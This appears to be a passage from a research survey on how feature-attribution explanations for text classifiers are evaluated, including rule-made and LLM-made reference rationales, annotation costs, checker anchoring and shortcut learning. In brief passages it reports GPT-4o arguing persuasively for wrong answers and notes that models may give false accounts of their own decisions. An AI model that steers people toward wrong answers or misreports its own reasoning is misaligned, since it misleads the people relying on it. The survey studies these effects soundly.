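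They then measured reliance on the marked words with attribution methods they had not used in training. One was DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through all the layers of the network. The first two columns of the table show how well the attribution scores separate rationale words from other words, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

| Training | Last-layer attention | DecompX | F1 on SST | F1 on Movies |
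|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Strict limit on last-layer attention | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Strict limit on attention combined across layers | 63.2 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

With the ordinary penalty, attention in the last layer became much more like the rationales, but the DecompX score hardly changed. The model had learned to adjust its attention weights where the penalty applied, while its earlier layers continued to use other words.

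To make the model rely more on the marked words, Ferreira and colleagues had to set a strict limit on the disagreement and apply it to attention from all layers. This raised the DecompX score to 81.3 but lowered F1 on both SST and Movies. The treebank rationales may leave out words that the model needs, or the strict limit may make training harder. In either case, the better results on Movies with the ordinary penalty did not come from greater reliance on the marked words.

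Kamp and colleagues found no consistent benefit on SST either. They trained four small language models with a penalty on last-layer attention and compared them with models trained on labels alone. F1 was unchanged for three models and 3% higher for the fourth, but all four 95% confidence intervals included zero change. They tested the SST-trained models only on sentences from the same dataset, where Joshi and colleagues had also found little effect.

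They also found that, across six datasets, rationales with good sufficiency scores did not reliably improve the models. People's ability to guess a label from the marked words is therefore weak evidence that those words will help in training, although the study measured sufficiency for models, not people.

### Good enough for training, but not for scoring

Training can succeed with rationales that would make poor explanations. Joshi and colleagues give an example from hate speech detection, where models tend to flag too many posts containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay". The rule marks these group names as unimportant and every other word as important. This would work badly as a reference explanation, because an explanation consisting only of "the" would have perfect precision.

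It was still useful in training, at least with a penalty that requires only that important words score higher than unimportant ones. With this penalty, bias fell from 1.11 to 0.56 on the dataset used for training, and accuracy on an unseen dataset rose from 89.4% to 92.8%. Bias here is the sum, over all groups, of the gap between each group's false alarm rate and the overall rate. Four stricter penalties, which demand particular scores for each word, made the bias worse. Rough rationales may therefore work only if the training method doesn't force the model to match them closely.

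Extra words also seem to do little harm in training. On HateXplain, Kamp and colleagues trained four models with rationales that contained either every word marked by any annotator or only the words marked by all of them. The longer rationales helped three of the models more, and the fourth equally.

Mistakes in the reference matter more for scoring because every one changes the result. The film example shows how the choice of reference can reverse a ranking, since the treebank reference is "not remotely funny" and the word list's is "funny".

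| Explanation | Token F1 against treebank rationale | Token F1 against word list |
|---|---|---|
| not remotely funny | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| funny | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| film funny | 0.40 | 0.67 |

When explanations are scored against the word list, the one that makes the most sense to a reader ranks last. A model trained with such a reference can make up for its flaws by learning from the label, but nothing corrects for them in an evaluation.

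A word list's mistakes are also unlikely to affect all attribution methods equally. Ju and colleagues reproduce three methods' scores for the phrase "used to be my favorite". Only contextual decomposition identified "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A word list would mark only "favorite" and so penalise contextual decomposition for including "used to be", which reverses the meaning of "favorite".

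## Language models as annotators in place of rules

A word list can't capture that "used to be" cancels "favorite", and the chatbot rule drops "aircraft" because of its place in the parse tree. A large language model could avoid both mistakes. The researcher writes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language, and the model returns the words that justify a text's label. This method requires no parser or word list, and it works for chatbot requests, reviews and hate speech. The returned words are a silver standard because no person chose them.

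### Is the output reliable?

Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya mention this alternative but reject it because explanations from language models might be unreliable and are therefore hard to use in business, citing two papers from 2022. Models have improved greatly since then. "Unreliable" is also ambiguous. A model may give a false account of how it reached its own decision, but that does little harm if its marks are only used to score another model's explanations, because those marks need to match what people would mark.

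Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, tested this with four fairly small open models. Each model classified a text and then marked the words behind its answer. On English film reviews, agreement with human marks was mostly moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.4 to 0.6. On news articles about forced labour, agreement depended on the type of abuse. Kappa was 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime, which articles tend to describe with words such as "hours" and "day", but only 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability, which lacks such obvious keywords.

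People and models also seemed to look for different evidence in these articles. Among the marked words that most affected the models' predictions, those chosen by people more often described personal experience, such as "One year I was pregnant", while those chosen by models included more figures and names of organisations.

On several harder tasks, language models agree with human annotators less than the annotators agree with each other. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found this for errors in translations, and *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found it for propaganda techniques in news articles.

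| Words to mark | Measure | People with each other | Models with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for or against climate claims (Brandl and Eberle) | Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.12–0.24 |
| Translation errors (*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*) | F1 for overlap | 0.45 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Propaganda techniques (Kasner and colleagues) | gamma, which corrects for chance | 0.31 | at most 0.16 |

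The climate figures may even flatter the models, because Brandl and Eberle compared marks only where the model had chosen the right label.

However, a model can be right even when its annotations match people's poorly. Kasner and colleagues also had models and crowdworkers mark errors in short texts generated from data, such as weather forecasts. The strongest models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The researchers then judged a sample of the marks and accepted 49.5% of those from models and 45.3% of those from crowdworkers, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the models' sample also included propaganda. The models' correct marks had only a 24% overlap with human marks, or 51% ignoring the type of error.

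Model-made marks can be about as good as crowdworkers' marks on some tasks and much worse than experts' on others, so the evidence doesn't support a general claim that they are unreliable. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Calibration, prompts and a filter

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, describes a procedure for producing such marks in bulk. Mihaila needed them to train ExpNet, a small network that predicts which words people would consider important from the attention weights of BERT. The training data came from HateXplain, which has human rationales, and from two datasets that have none: SST-2 and CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A language model supplied the missing rationales in three stages:

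1. Calibration. Four models marked posts from HateXplain, and Mihaila compared their marks with the human ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best.
2. Choice of prompt. Mihaila had 30 sentences from each of the other two datasets marked by hand, used them to refine the instructions, and chose the best of seven prompts. The prompts asked for a label, the words that justify it and a brief explanation.
3. Annotation and filtering. The model marked thousands of sentences. Mihaila kept only those where the model's label was correct, then spot-checked the results for incoherent marks.

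This left 5,971 training sentences from SST-2 and 2,426 from CoLA. The chosen prompts had these scores against human marks:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| CoLA | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

These F1 scores pool all the words. A second average gives 0.69 for SST-2, and another table lists 0.81 for CoLA, but Mihaila does not explain the difference. Mihaila also does not report the F1 on HateXplain, where the human marks already existed.

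A Token F1 of 0.66 is good for SST-2. Jakobsen and colleagues found 0.52 to 0.64 between groups of people on that dataset, and marking every word would score about 0.46. Judging from the precision and recall, the model marked about a third more words than people did. Ungrammatical sentences are easier to annotate, probably because the error is usually in one place.

The scores may be somewhat too high, because they come from the best of seven prompts, and with only a few dozen examples a prompt can come first partly by luck. Trying several prompts is still sensible, since the wording affects the scores. When Kasner and colleagues removed the detailed guidelines from their prompt, the F1 of Llama 3.3 fell from 0.20 to 0.11. Adding five worked examples raised it to 0.25, but the same examples lowered the F1 of DeepSeek-R1 from 0.25 to 0.21.

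Mihaila's figure of 15 for the average number of marked words in CoLA is probably wrong too. Because of this figure, Mihaila took the 15 highest-scoring words from each competing attribution method. Several of these methods found every word in the reference, but only about 21.5% of the words they picked were correct. Since 21.5% of 15 is 3.2, the references in the test set can't average more than about three words. The language model's precision could also hardly have been 0.85 if it had marked 15 words per sentence. Taking 15 words put the other methods at a disadvantage by making them mark far too many, which casts doubt on ExpNet's lead on CoLA (an F1 of 0.468 against 0.356 for the best competitor).

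The label filter removes explanations of wrong answers, but a model can choose the right label and still mark the wrong words. The filter also makes the dataset easier by removing sentences that the model misclassified. This hardly matters for English film reviews, which even the small models in Brandl and Eberle's study classified almost perfectly. On the articles about forced labour, their F1 for the label was between 0.25 and 0.79, so a filter could remove many of the difficult ones.

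### Why checkers may agree too easily

Mihaila's test sets need a more trustworthy reference than the training data does. According to the main text, two people independently annotated them, but according to the appendix, they verified rationales that the language model had generated, and only for 195 of the 436 SST-2 examples and 51 of the 161 CoLA examples. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.84 for SST-2 and 0.64 for CoLA.

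*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports the same numbers of examples and the same agreement, so both papers apparently rely on a single check, and both describe it in the same conflicting ways. LIME-LLM is a version of LIME that replaces words with fluent alternatives instead of deleting them. Its evaluation uses 50 examples from each dataset.

The difference between marking and verifying matters because people who start from the same proposal can agree without having made the same judgement. Suppose two people working from scratch annotate the review that calls a film "dreary", "muddled" and "offensive". If one marks "dreary" and "muddled" and the other marks "dreary" and "offensive", their Token F1 is 0.5. If a model instead proposes "dreary" and "muddled", both people may accept, since both words are good reasons. Their agreement is then perfect, but neither has decided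 that "offensive" is unimportant, and they may not have looked for missing words.

Checkers may also be biased towards the proposal they are checking, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, found it among people who corrected the output of taggers and parsers. The corrected trees were worse than trees people made without such help, and parsers scored against them looked more accurate than they were. If the same happens with rationales, a language model will score too high against references that people made by correcting its marks.

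In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how plausible answers to commonsense questions were. Some people also saw an argument for or against the answer, written by GPT-4o. The table shows how the average rating differed from ratings that an earlier study had collected without arguments.

| | Social questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
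| Wrong answer, argument for it | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Wrong answer, argument against it | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Right answer, argument for it | −0.26 | −0.44 |
| Right answer, argument against it | −1.39 | −1.08 |

Most ratings moved in the direction of the argument, even though people can judge common sense without help. But arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious can make it seem doubtful.

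The study by Palta and colleagues concerns free text, and nobody in it checked marked words. A highlighted word contains no argument, so it could influence checkers less. But Mihaila's prompts also asked the model to explain its marks briefly. If the checkers saw these explanations, the study would be more directly relevant. Neither paper reports whether they did.

None of this shows that the agreement of 0.84 is inflated. Mihaila attributes it to the obvious sentiment words that film reviews often contain. Because the texts and the task differ, comparing this figure with the alpha of 0.49 that Muscato and colleagues give for the rationales in HateXplain would not show that the model's marks are better than human ones. It would help to know how many of the model's marks the checkers changed, and how well the final marks match those of people who never saw the model's proposals.

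Agreement can also rise without help from a model. In *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026), people marked hate speech from scratch in English, Hindi and Telugu. At first, agreement was between 61% and 80%. After further guidance sessions, the annotators marked the data again and reached a kappa between 0.81 and 0.85. They may have learned to apply the definition more carefully, or just picked up the same conventions.

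### Cost per item

The most recent estimate comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*. They put the cost of one human evaluation at $0.60 and the cost of one by GPT-6 Astra at $0.017. The human figure assumes three people who each take one minute and earn $12 an hour:

3 × (1/60) × $12 = $0.60

The cost figures exclude recruitment and training. They are for judging whether a written explanation fitted an image, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of marking words.

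Kasner and colleagues report that marking words in a text of about 118 words costs $0.50 with crowdworkers, about one cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than half a cent with o3-mini. In *FLOWSTEP* (2026), a study of software workflows, models judged 350 samples for $0.07 to $1.41 in total, or at most about 0.4 cents each.

For the 21,000 chatbot requests, these prices give the following totals:

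| Annotator | Price per item | 21,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Three people (Lee and colleagues) | $0.60 | $12,600 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Lee and colleagues) | $0.017 | $357 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Kasner and colleagues) | $0.0105 | $221 |
| o3-mini (Kasner and colleagues) | $0.0036 | $76 |

The requests are much shorter than the texts in Kasner's study, so the actual cost for those two models would probably be lower. A parser and a rule are cheaper still, but saving a few hundred dollars is a weak reason to accept worse explanations. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya argue that small companies can't afford models like GPT-4, which is a reasonable concern if the model has to answer every customer, but annotation happens only once. Cost can still matter to individual researchers, and it made Mihaila stop at about 6,000 film reviews.

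These prices also exclude the human work needed to check how well the model annotates. Lee and colleagues needed human annotations to discover that their first judge, GPT-5, was almost useless, with a kappa of only 0.145 against people's judgements. Kappa rose to 0.418 after they rewrote the guidelines, added five examples and switched to GPT-6 Astra.

If people check every item, most of the cost is their labor. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), models annotated stories and people verified the results. This took 24 hours instead of an estimated 69, but people spent about 21 of the 24 hours checking. The model fees were less than one yuan for 64 stories.

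### Where rules still have an advantage

Marks made by a rule are easier to reproduce than marks made by a language model. With the same parser and the same steps, anyone should get the same marks years later. A company can change or withdraw a model, and small changes to a prompt can alter the results. It can also be unclear which model a paper used. The main text of *LIME-LLM* attributes the marks for SST-2 and CoLA to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the appendix names Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Open models reduce the problem, because researchers can store a copy. Rule-based explanations aren't always reproducible either. Some of Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya's printed explanations don't follow from their published steps.

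Errors in a rule are also easier to find, because a researcher can predict many of them from the rule's steps before looking at any data. A model's errors are less regular, and researchers usually find them only by checking a sample. Asking the model for its reasons helps only to a limited extent. Kasner and colleagues judged only about half of the reasons correct, and GPT-4o sometimes marked a passage as an error while explaining that it was accurate.

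One of the model's main advantages over the chatbot rule is that it can use the label to look for evidence of a particular intent. But a model given a wrong label may find reasons for that too. GPT-4o wrote arguments for wrong answers that were persuasive enough to raise people's ratings. Letting the model choose the label first, as Mihaila did, guards against this but loses the sentences it mislabels.

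Models can also attempt almost any sentence, while Tang and Surdeanu's patterns matched only about a fifth to a quarter of the relations. The main exception may be offensive text. Mihaila and colleagues tested an earlier method called LLiMe, which has a language model paraphrase the input. It failed on 86% of the hate speech examples and none of the film reviews, probably because of safety filters. Asking a model to mark words may trigger fewer refusals than asking it to write new insults, and Rehman and colleagues did get three models to mark hate speech.

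The same prompt can be translated into many languages, while someone would have to adapt the chatbot rule to each, but the quality of the annotations can suffer. In Brandl and Eberle's study, kappa fell to about 0.3 for two of the models on Danish film reviews and for one of them on Italian ones. Rehman and colleagues give a Hindi example that means "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." The models identified "dogs" as offensive but missed the expressions for feeling offended and barking, which the human annotator had marked. A dependency rule could not identify these expressions as insulting either.

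### No direct comparison yet

None of the studies cited here compares a dependency rule, a language model and human annotators on the same texts. The study by Rehman and colleagues comes closest, with marks from people, three language models and LIME. The table shows Token F1 against the human marks. LIME was used to explain two classifiers trained without human rationales, and the table gives the better of the two results. The last row is a rough estimate based on the average lengths of posts and rationales.

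| | English | Hindi | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Mistral | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Every word | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

In English and Hindi, the language models did at least as well as LIME and better than marking every word. In Telugu, marking every word would probably beat all of them, because the posts average six or seven words and people marked about half of those words. The Telugu posts were originally in Latin script, and Rehman and colleagues attribute the models' poor results to errors in converting them.

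Chatbot requests are short too, so a comparison on them would need the same trivial baseline. The 586 hand-parsed test sentences of the ATIS treebank would be a good place to start. Once people had marked them, adding a language model to the comparison would cost about $10 at the price Lee and colleagues give. Adding one would show whether the model keeps "aircraft" where the rule drops it, and whether it makes new mistakes where the rule is right.

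## When the model uses words that neither rules nor people would mark

A comparison on the ATIS requests would show whether a rule or a language model comes closer to human marks, but not which words a classifier used to label those requests. A classifier may rely on a word that nobody would mark, as one did with "Posting" in newsgroup messages. An explanation that correctly reports such a word loses points whether people, a rule or a language model made the reference.

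### What should matter and what did

Jacovi and Goldberg give two reasons for keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. First, people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Second, references that depend on correct labels show what a model should do, but a faithful explanation must account for wrong predictions too. They wrote about human labels, but rules have the same problem, because whoever writes a rule decides in advance which words matter, such as verbs and their objects. Reversing the reference when the model is wrong, as Ding and Koehn did, only replaces one assumption about the model with another.

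To test how far a model can depart from human reasoning, Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions about English passages, where it reached 65.7% accuracy. They then deleted the questions, leaving only the passages and answer options. BERT kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, although a random choice among four options would match it only 25% of the time. In most of these cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. People would mark the part of the passage that answers the question, but a model that often gives the same answer without the question probably relies on something else.

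Ju and colleagues still see some value in agreement with human marks. Most attribution methods never see the reference, so a good match plausibly comes from the model. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the explanation may accurately show that the model uses unexpected words. The argument from agreement fails for a model that was trained to match the reference, and for a method that favours the right position in the sentence by default, as gradient × input did with "this mouse".

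### A faithful explanation that scores zero

In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) created a sentiment classifier with a known fault. They removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from SST and trained BERT on the rest, so "movie" always came with a positive label. On test reviews containing the word, accuracy was only 47.5%, which would fit a model that labels nearly all of them positive.

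One review reads "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie". Suppose the model classifies it as positive only because of the word "movie". Most people would mark the three adjectives, and so would a rule based on a list of sentiment words.

| Explanation | Faithful to this model? | Token F1 against the adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| movie | yes | 0 |
| gorgeous, witty, seductive | no | 1 |

A developer who used this reference to choose an attribution method would pick the one that hides the fault.

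The chatbot rule would go wrong differently. It keeps the root of the phrase and drops adjectives, so it would output "movie". The faithful explanation would then get a perfect score, and the developer would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong.

### Evidence that models take such routes

The best-known evidence comes from inference tasks, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models check whether all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. This shortcut works well on MNLI, a large training set for the task, where they counted 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it.

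HANS is a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs, built from templates, in which the words overlap completely. The first sentence implies the second in half of the pairs but not in the rest, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were almost always right when the first sentence implied the second, but their accuracy on the other pairs was mostly below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got every pair wrong in which the subject and object had swapped places.

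No set of marked words describes this shortcut well. An annotator would probably mark "was paid by" and "paid", which show that the roles are reversed. The model's prediction depends on whether every word recurs, so "doctor" and "actor" affect it just as much.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tested for such shortcuts by editing real sentence pairs. A language model proposed surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence, and wrote each as a line of code that could search the dataset. Statistical tests selected ten patterns associated with a label. GPT-4o then rewrote sentences to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second language model checked the result. If the classifier became less confident in the associated label, it had been using the pattern.

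BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used one of the patterns, although pairs with it had about ten times the usual odds of being contradictions. A strong association in the training data therefore does not prove that a model uses it. The edits are imperfect because they can change other things too, but in a manual check of 100, the right answer stayed the same in 94.

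The same procedure found no shortcuts on film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 words or patterns across two datasets, and removing them while keeping the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions. They had expected this, because the task is about words that express sentiment. The result comes from one training run of one model, but it suggests that the objection is less serious for sentiment than for inference.

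BERT and RoBERTa are old models by now, though much of the research on reference explanations uses them, including the experiments with the chatbot rule. According to *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), nearly all the research on how models handle reordered or missing words also predates models that follow instructions. The evidence on newer models is less direct:

- *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models still tend to rely on word overlap in HANS after ordinary fine-tuning.
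- Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that models can associate a task with the sequence of parts of speech in its instructions. OLMo-2-7B, an open model, classified the sentiment of tweets with an accuracy of 0.85 when the instruction had a familiar pattern and 0.48 when the pattern came from another domain.
- Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined how frontier models solve science problems. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers that counted as correct came from a shortcut instead of the intended reasoning.

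The result for OLMo-2-7B is uncertain because Shaib and colleagues partly used the model's accuracy to decide which patterns were familiar. If the finding holds, it is another that highlighted words can't represent, since a sequence of parts of speech is not a word. The science problems show that frontier models also reach right answers by incorrect methods, but those problems involve whole solutions rather than marked words.

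### Tests without a reference have their own problems

One response is to drop the reference and change the input instead, as the comprehensiveness metric does. Ju and colleagues showed that the result depends on how the words are removed. They compared three attribution methods on the same sentiment model, each time altering the 20% of words with the highest scores:

- When the test deleted the words, the best method was leave-one-out, which scores each word by deleting it.
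- When the test replaced them with words that BERT considered likely, the best was Marg, which scores words by making such replacements.
- HEDGE, which blanks out the rest of the sentence to score a phrase, came last on both tests. It came first once Ju and colleagues blanked out the unimportant words instead.

Each method did best on the test that most resembled it. Such a test measures how similar two attribution methods are, and neither method is known to be correct.

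Ju and colleagues also object to stability tests, such as the one in which Ding and Koehn replace nouns. If the scores change but the prediction doesn't, the attribution method may be unreliable, or the model may have reached the same answer in a different way, which can easily happen when there are only two possible answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to have counterexamples, because an explanation simplifies the model and so leaves something out. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. There is still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating it as an open problem, because each test makes different assumptions and the conclusions vary between tasks and models.

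### Planting words that the model must use

Another way to get a trustworthy reference is to decide in advance what the model will rely on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented words to film reviews and Wikipedia comments and made the labels depend on them. They tried three kinds of shortcut: a single word that determined the label, a word that counted only if a second one was also present, and a pair of words whose order determined the label.

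Adding the altered texts to the original training data enlarged it by 20%. Tests showed that models trained on this mixed data had learned the shortcut. On new texts that all contained it, they were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in those texts could have given the answer.

Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of an explanation's top one or two words that belonged to the shortcut. The table shows the published scores averaged over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut.

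| Attribution method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of masked or unknown words | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

The simplest method was almost perfect for BERT but the worst of the five for the LSTM. Small choices also mattered, such as how to turn a word's gradient into a single score. The gradient's length counts every number in it regardless of sign. Averaging the numbers lets positive and negative values cancel out, and precision for BERT then fell below 0.5.

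These results cast doubt on the scores against the chatbot rule, because most of those scores came from integrated gradients. If the method often misses a planted word that BERT certainly uses, it may also miss the words BERT uses in a flight request. Such misses are unlikely to fully explain the low agreement with the rule, however. LIME was much better at finding planted words in BERT, yet on ATIS its explanations agreed with the rule even less.

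LIME and the plain gradient, whose preferences Kamp and colleagues found closer to people's, were also better than integrated gradients at finding planted words in BERT. A researcher who chose a method by comparing it with human explanations might therefore have picked a good one for BERT, but could have picked a poor one for the LSTM.

### Making the original words useless

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, went further and removed the original task by giving 12,000 beer reviews random positive or negative labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A model that ignored the articles would be right about half the time, but their models were right more than 97% of the time on 1,000 test reviews, which is practically impossible by luck.

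An annotator would mark phrases like "very fresh tasting" in these reviews, and the chatbot rule would delete "the" as a stop word, so both references would be completely wrong about this model.

Attention weights were little better. The model depended only on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, but they received an average of 10.3% of the attention over 11 training runs. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, and those in the other half were decoys. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention and the decoys 12.6%.

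Zhou and colleagues also tested two rationale models, which first select some words and then predict the label from those alone. In the simple version, both selected mostly the right articles, though one tended to pick the first few words when it was allowed very few. With decoys, they selected almost only articles, but often the wrong ones, especially in one model. Because these models predict only from the selected words, the useful words must be among them, but some of the selected words may not be useful.

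### Artificial grammars

Planting a word can only test whether a method finds single words or simple pairs. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) tested whether methods can find structure, meaning which parts of the input a model combines. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to recognise valid strings in artificial languages. In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same. A network that makes no mistakes must compare those two symbols, so a good method should give that pair the highest score.

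Each method's score reflects how highly it ranked the right pair, where 1 is perfect and about 0.5 is chance. The scores depended on what the method put in place of the symbols it removed. Group ablation, which removes two symbols together, scored 0.49 when it replaced them with zeros and 1.00 when it took replacements from valid strings. A method called Archipelago scored 0.24 with replacements from valid strings and 1.00 with replacements from invalid ones.

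Jumelet and Zuidema then tested English, using RoBERTa trained to recognise ungrammatical sentences in CoLA. They took their reference from spaCy's dependency parses, assuming that each word should interact strongly with the word it depends on. Several methods scored well above chance, the best at 0.76, but the findings from the artificial languages did not hold for English. Group ablation with replacements sampled from the training data had scored 0.94 on a language of nested brackets. A similar procedure scored 0.49 on English.

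The cause is unclear because the parse is a silver standard. The methods may work less well on real language, or RoBERTa may use grammatical dependencies less than the reference implies. Jumelet and Zuidema could rule out the second possibility for the artificial languages but not for English.

### How much can planted words show?

Defenders of ordinary references can reply that planted shortcuts are much simpler than natural reasoning, and the results partly support them. Gradient × input found every single-word shortcut in the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the label depended on two words. A method that passes the easy test may still fail harder ones. Failing the easy test is more informative, because if a method can't find the one word that decides the label, there is little reason to trust it on a request where several words contribute.

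Realism also has to be traded off against certainty about which words the model uses. Idahl and colleagues only removed some reviews, so the rest read naturally, but the model could still learn from "gorgeous" and "witty". The beer reviews leave no such doubt, but their labels are random and their grammar is odd. Editing real sentences, as Ravuru and Srivastava did and as one can do with subjects and verbs, is a reasonable compromise when the edit is easy to check.

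Another reply is that faithfulness isn't always the goal. If a chatbot shows a customer that it took "table" and "pub" to mean a restaurant booking, the customer mainly needs to see whether it got the request right. Words that look sensible can also help people label data or find ideas to test.

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) accepts such uses but argues that they don't justify claiming that language models explain why people make certain choices. Wang distinguishes predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires evidence that the account reflects what produced the choice. Wang proposes asking whether a weaker system could pass the same test, such as one that predicts the choice and then makes up a good reason.

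A program that ran the chatbot rule on each request and presented the output as the classifier's explanation would have a Token F1 of 1 against the silver standard. It would get this score for every classifier, even a broken one, because its output doesn't depend on the classifier. The test can therefore show that an explanation contains the expected words, but not that it explains the model.

### Which uses survive

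A silver standard can still measure plausibility as long as the rule agrees with people. The objection does not apply, because measuring plausibility does not require knowing which words the model used.

A rule can also still be used in training, where the purpose is to change what the model relies on. Success then has to be measured by something other than agreement with the rule's marks. Comprehensiveness fell after training on the chatbot rule, and Ferreira and colleagues found that a sentiment model could match its rationales in the last layer while its earlier layers worked as before. Accuracy on new kinds of text is a better test, and edits that change only the marked words are better still.

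A silver standard is safe for comparing attribution methods only on inputs where a separate check has shown that the model uses the marked words. Subject-verb agreement allows such a check. For chatbot requests, one could replace "flights" with "fares" and see whether the predicted intent changes. Without such a check, a low Token F1 is not enough to support Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya's interpretation that a model reasons badly.

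Disagreements between a word list and the model's explanations could help a developer find such words. Fewer than 3.3% of the reviews that Idahl and colleagues used contained "movie", so a developer who read 100 explanations at random would see it in about three and could easily miss the pattern. With a word list, the developer could check the explanations of every review in the dataset and count which unlisted words often score highly. Many would be punctuation or other noise from the attribution method, but "movie" should be among them, and deleting it from a few reviews would show whether the model depends on it.

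## Combining rule-made labels with a small human sample

People can mark a few hundred of the 21,000 requests to test whether a rule agrees with them well enough to measure plausibility, and the rule can mark the rest. Researchers can also use the human sample to correct the scores they calculate with the rule. At the speed estimated earlier for short requests, three people would need about 13 hours to mark 300 requests, at a cost of about $200 instead of $14,400 for the whole set.

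### Marking a sample without seeing the rule's output

The sample should be random, so that it has the same mix of requests as the full dataset. A random sample of 300 ATIS requests would include roughly 210 about flights and perhaps two about meals. A researcher who cares about rare intents has to draw extra requests with those intents, and then give each of these less weight in the overall average.

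Annotators should see the request and its label but not the words the rule marked, because people who check a proposed answer tend to be biased towards it. They also need instructions that fit the purpose of the annotation, because the instructions affect how many words people mark.

Unlike the label-guessing check, this design compares the words themselves. Low precision would show that the rules mark superfluous words such as "cities", and low recall would show that they miss words such as "aircraft". A chance-corrected measure, such as Krippendorff's alpha, helps to identify rules that score well only because they mark many words.

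These figures need a point of comparison, and the most useful is a held-out annotator. The researcher scores this annotator's marks against those of the other annotators, in the same way as the rule's marks. Two automatic baselines are also necessary. One marks random words, as many as the rule marks in each request, and the other marks every word that is not a stop word.

### The alternative annotator test

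The rule will rarely match people perfectly, so the researcher has to decide how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators. The calculation uses only the annotations, so it works for a rule too:

1. At least three people annotate the same texts. Between 50 and 100 texts are usually enough.
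2. Leave out one annotator. For each text, calculate how similar the rule's words are to those of the remaining annotators, on average. Do the same for the annotator who was left out. Token F1 can serve as the measure of similarity.
3. Calculate ρᵣ, the share of texts on which the rule scores at least as high as this annotator, and ρₕ, the share on which the annotator scores at least as high as the rule. Ties count towards both.
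4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρᵣ is greater than ρₕ − ε, where ε is an allowance for the cost of human work.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. The rule passes if the result is significant for at least half of the annotators.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers, or less if the annotators often disagree. In their experiments with language models, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05.

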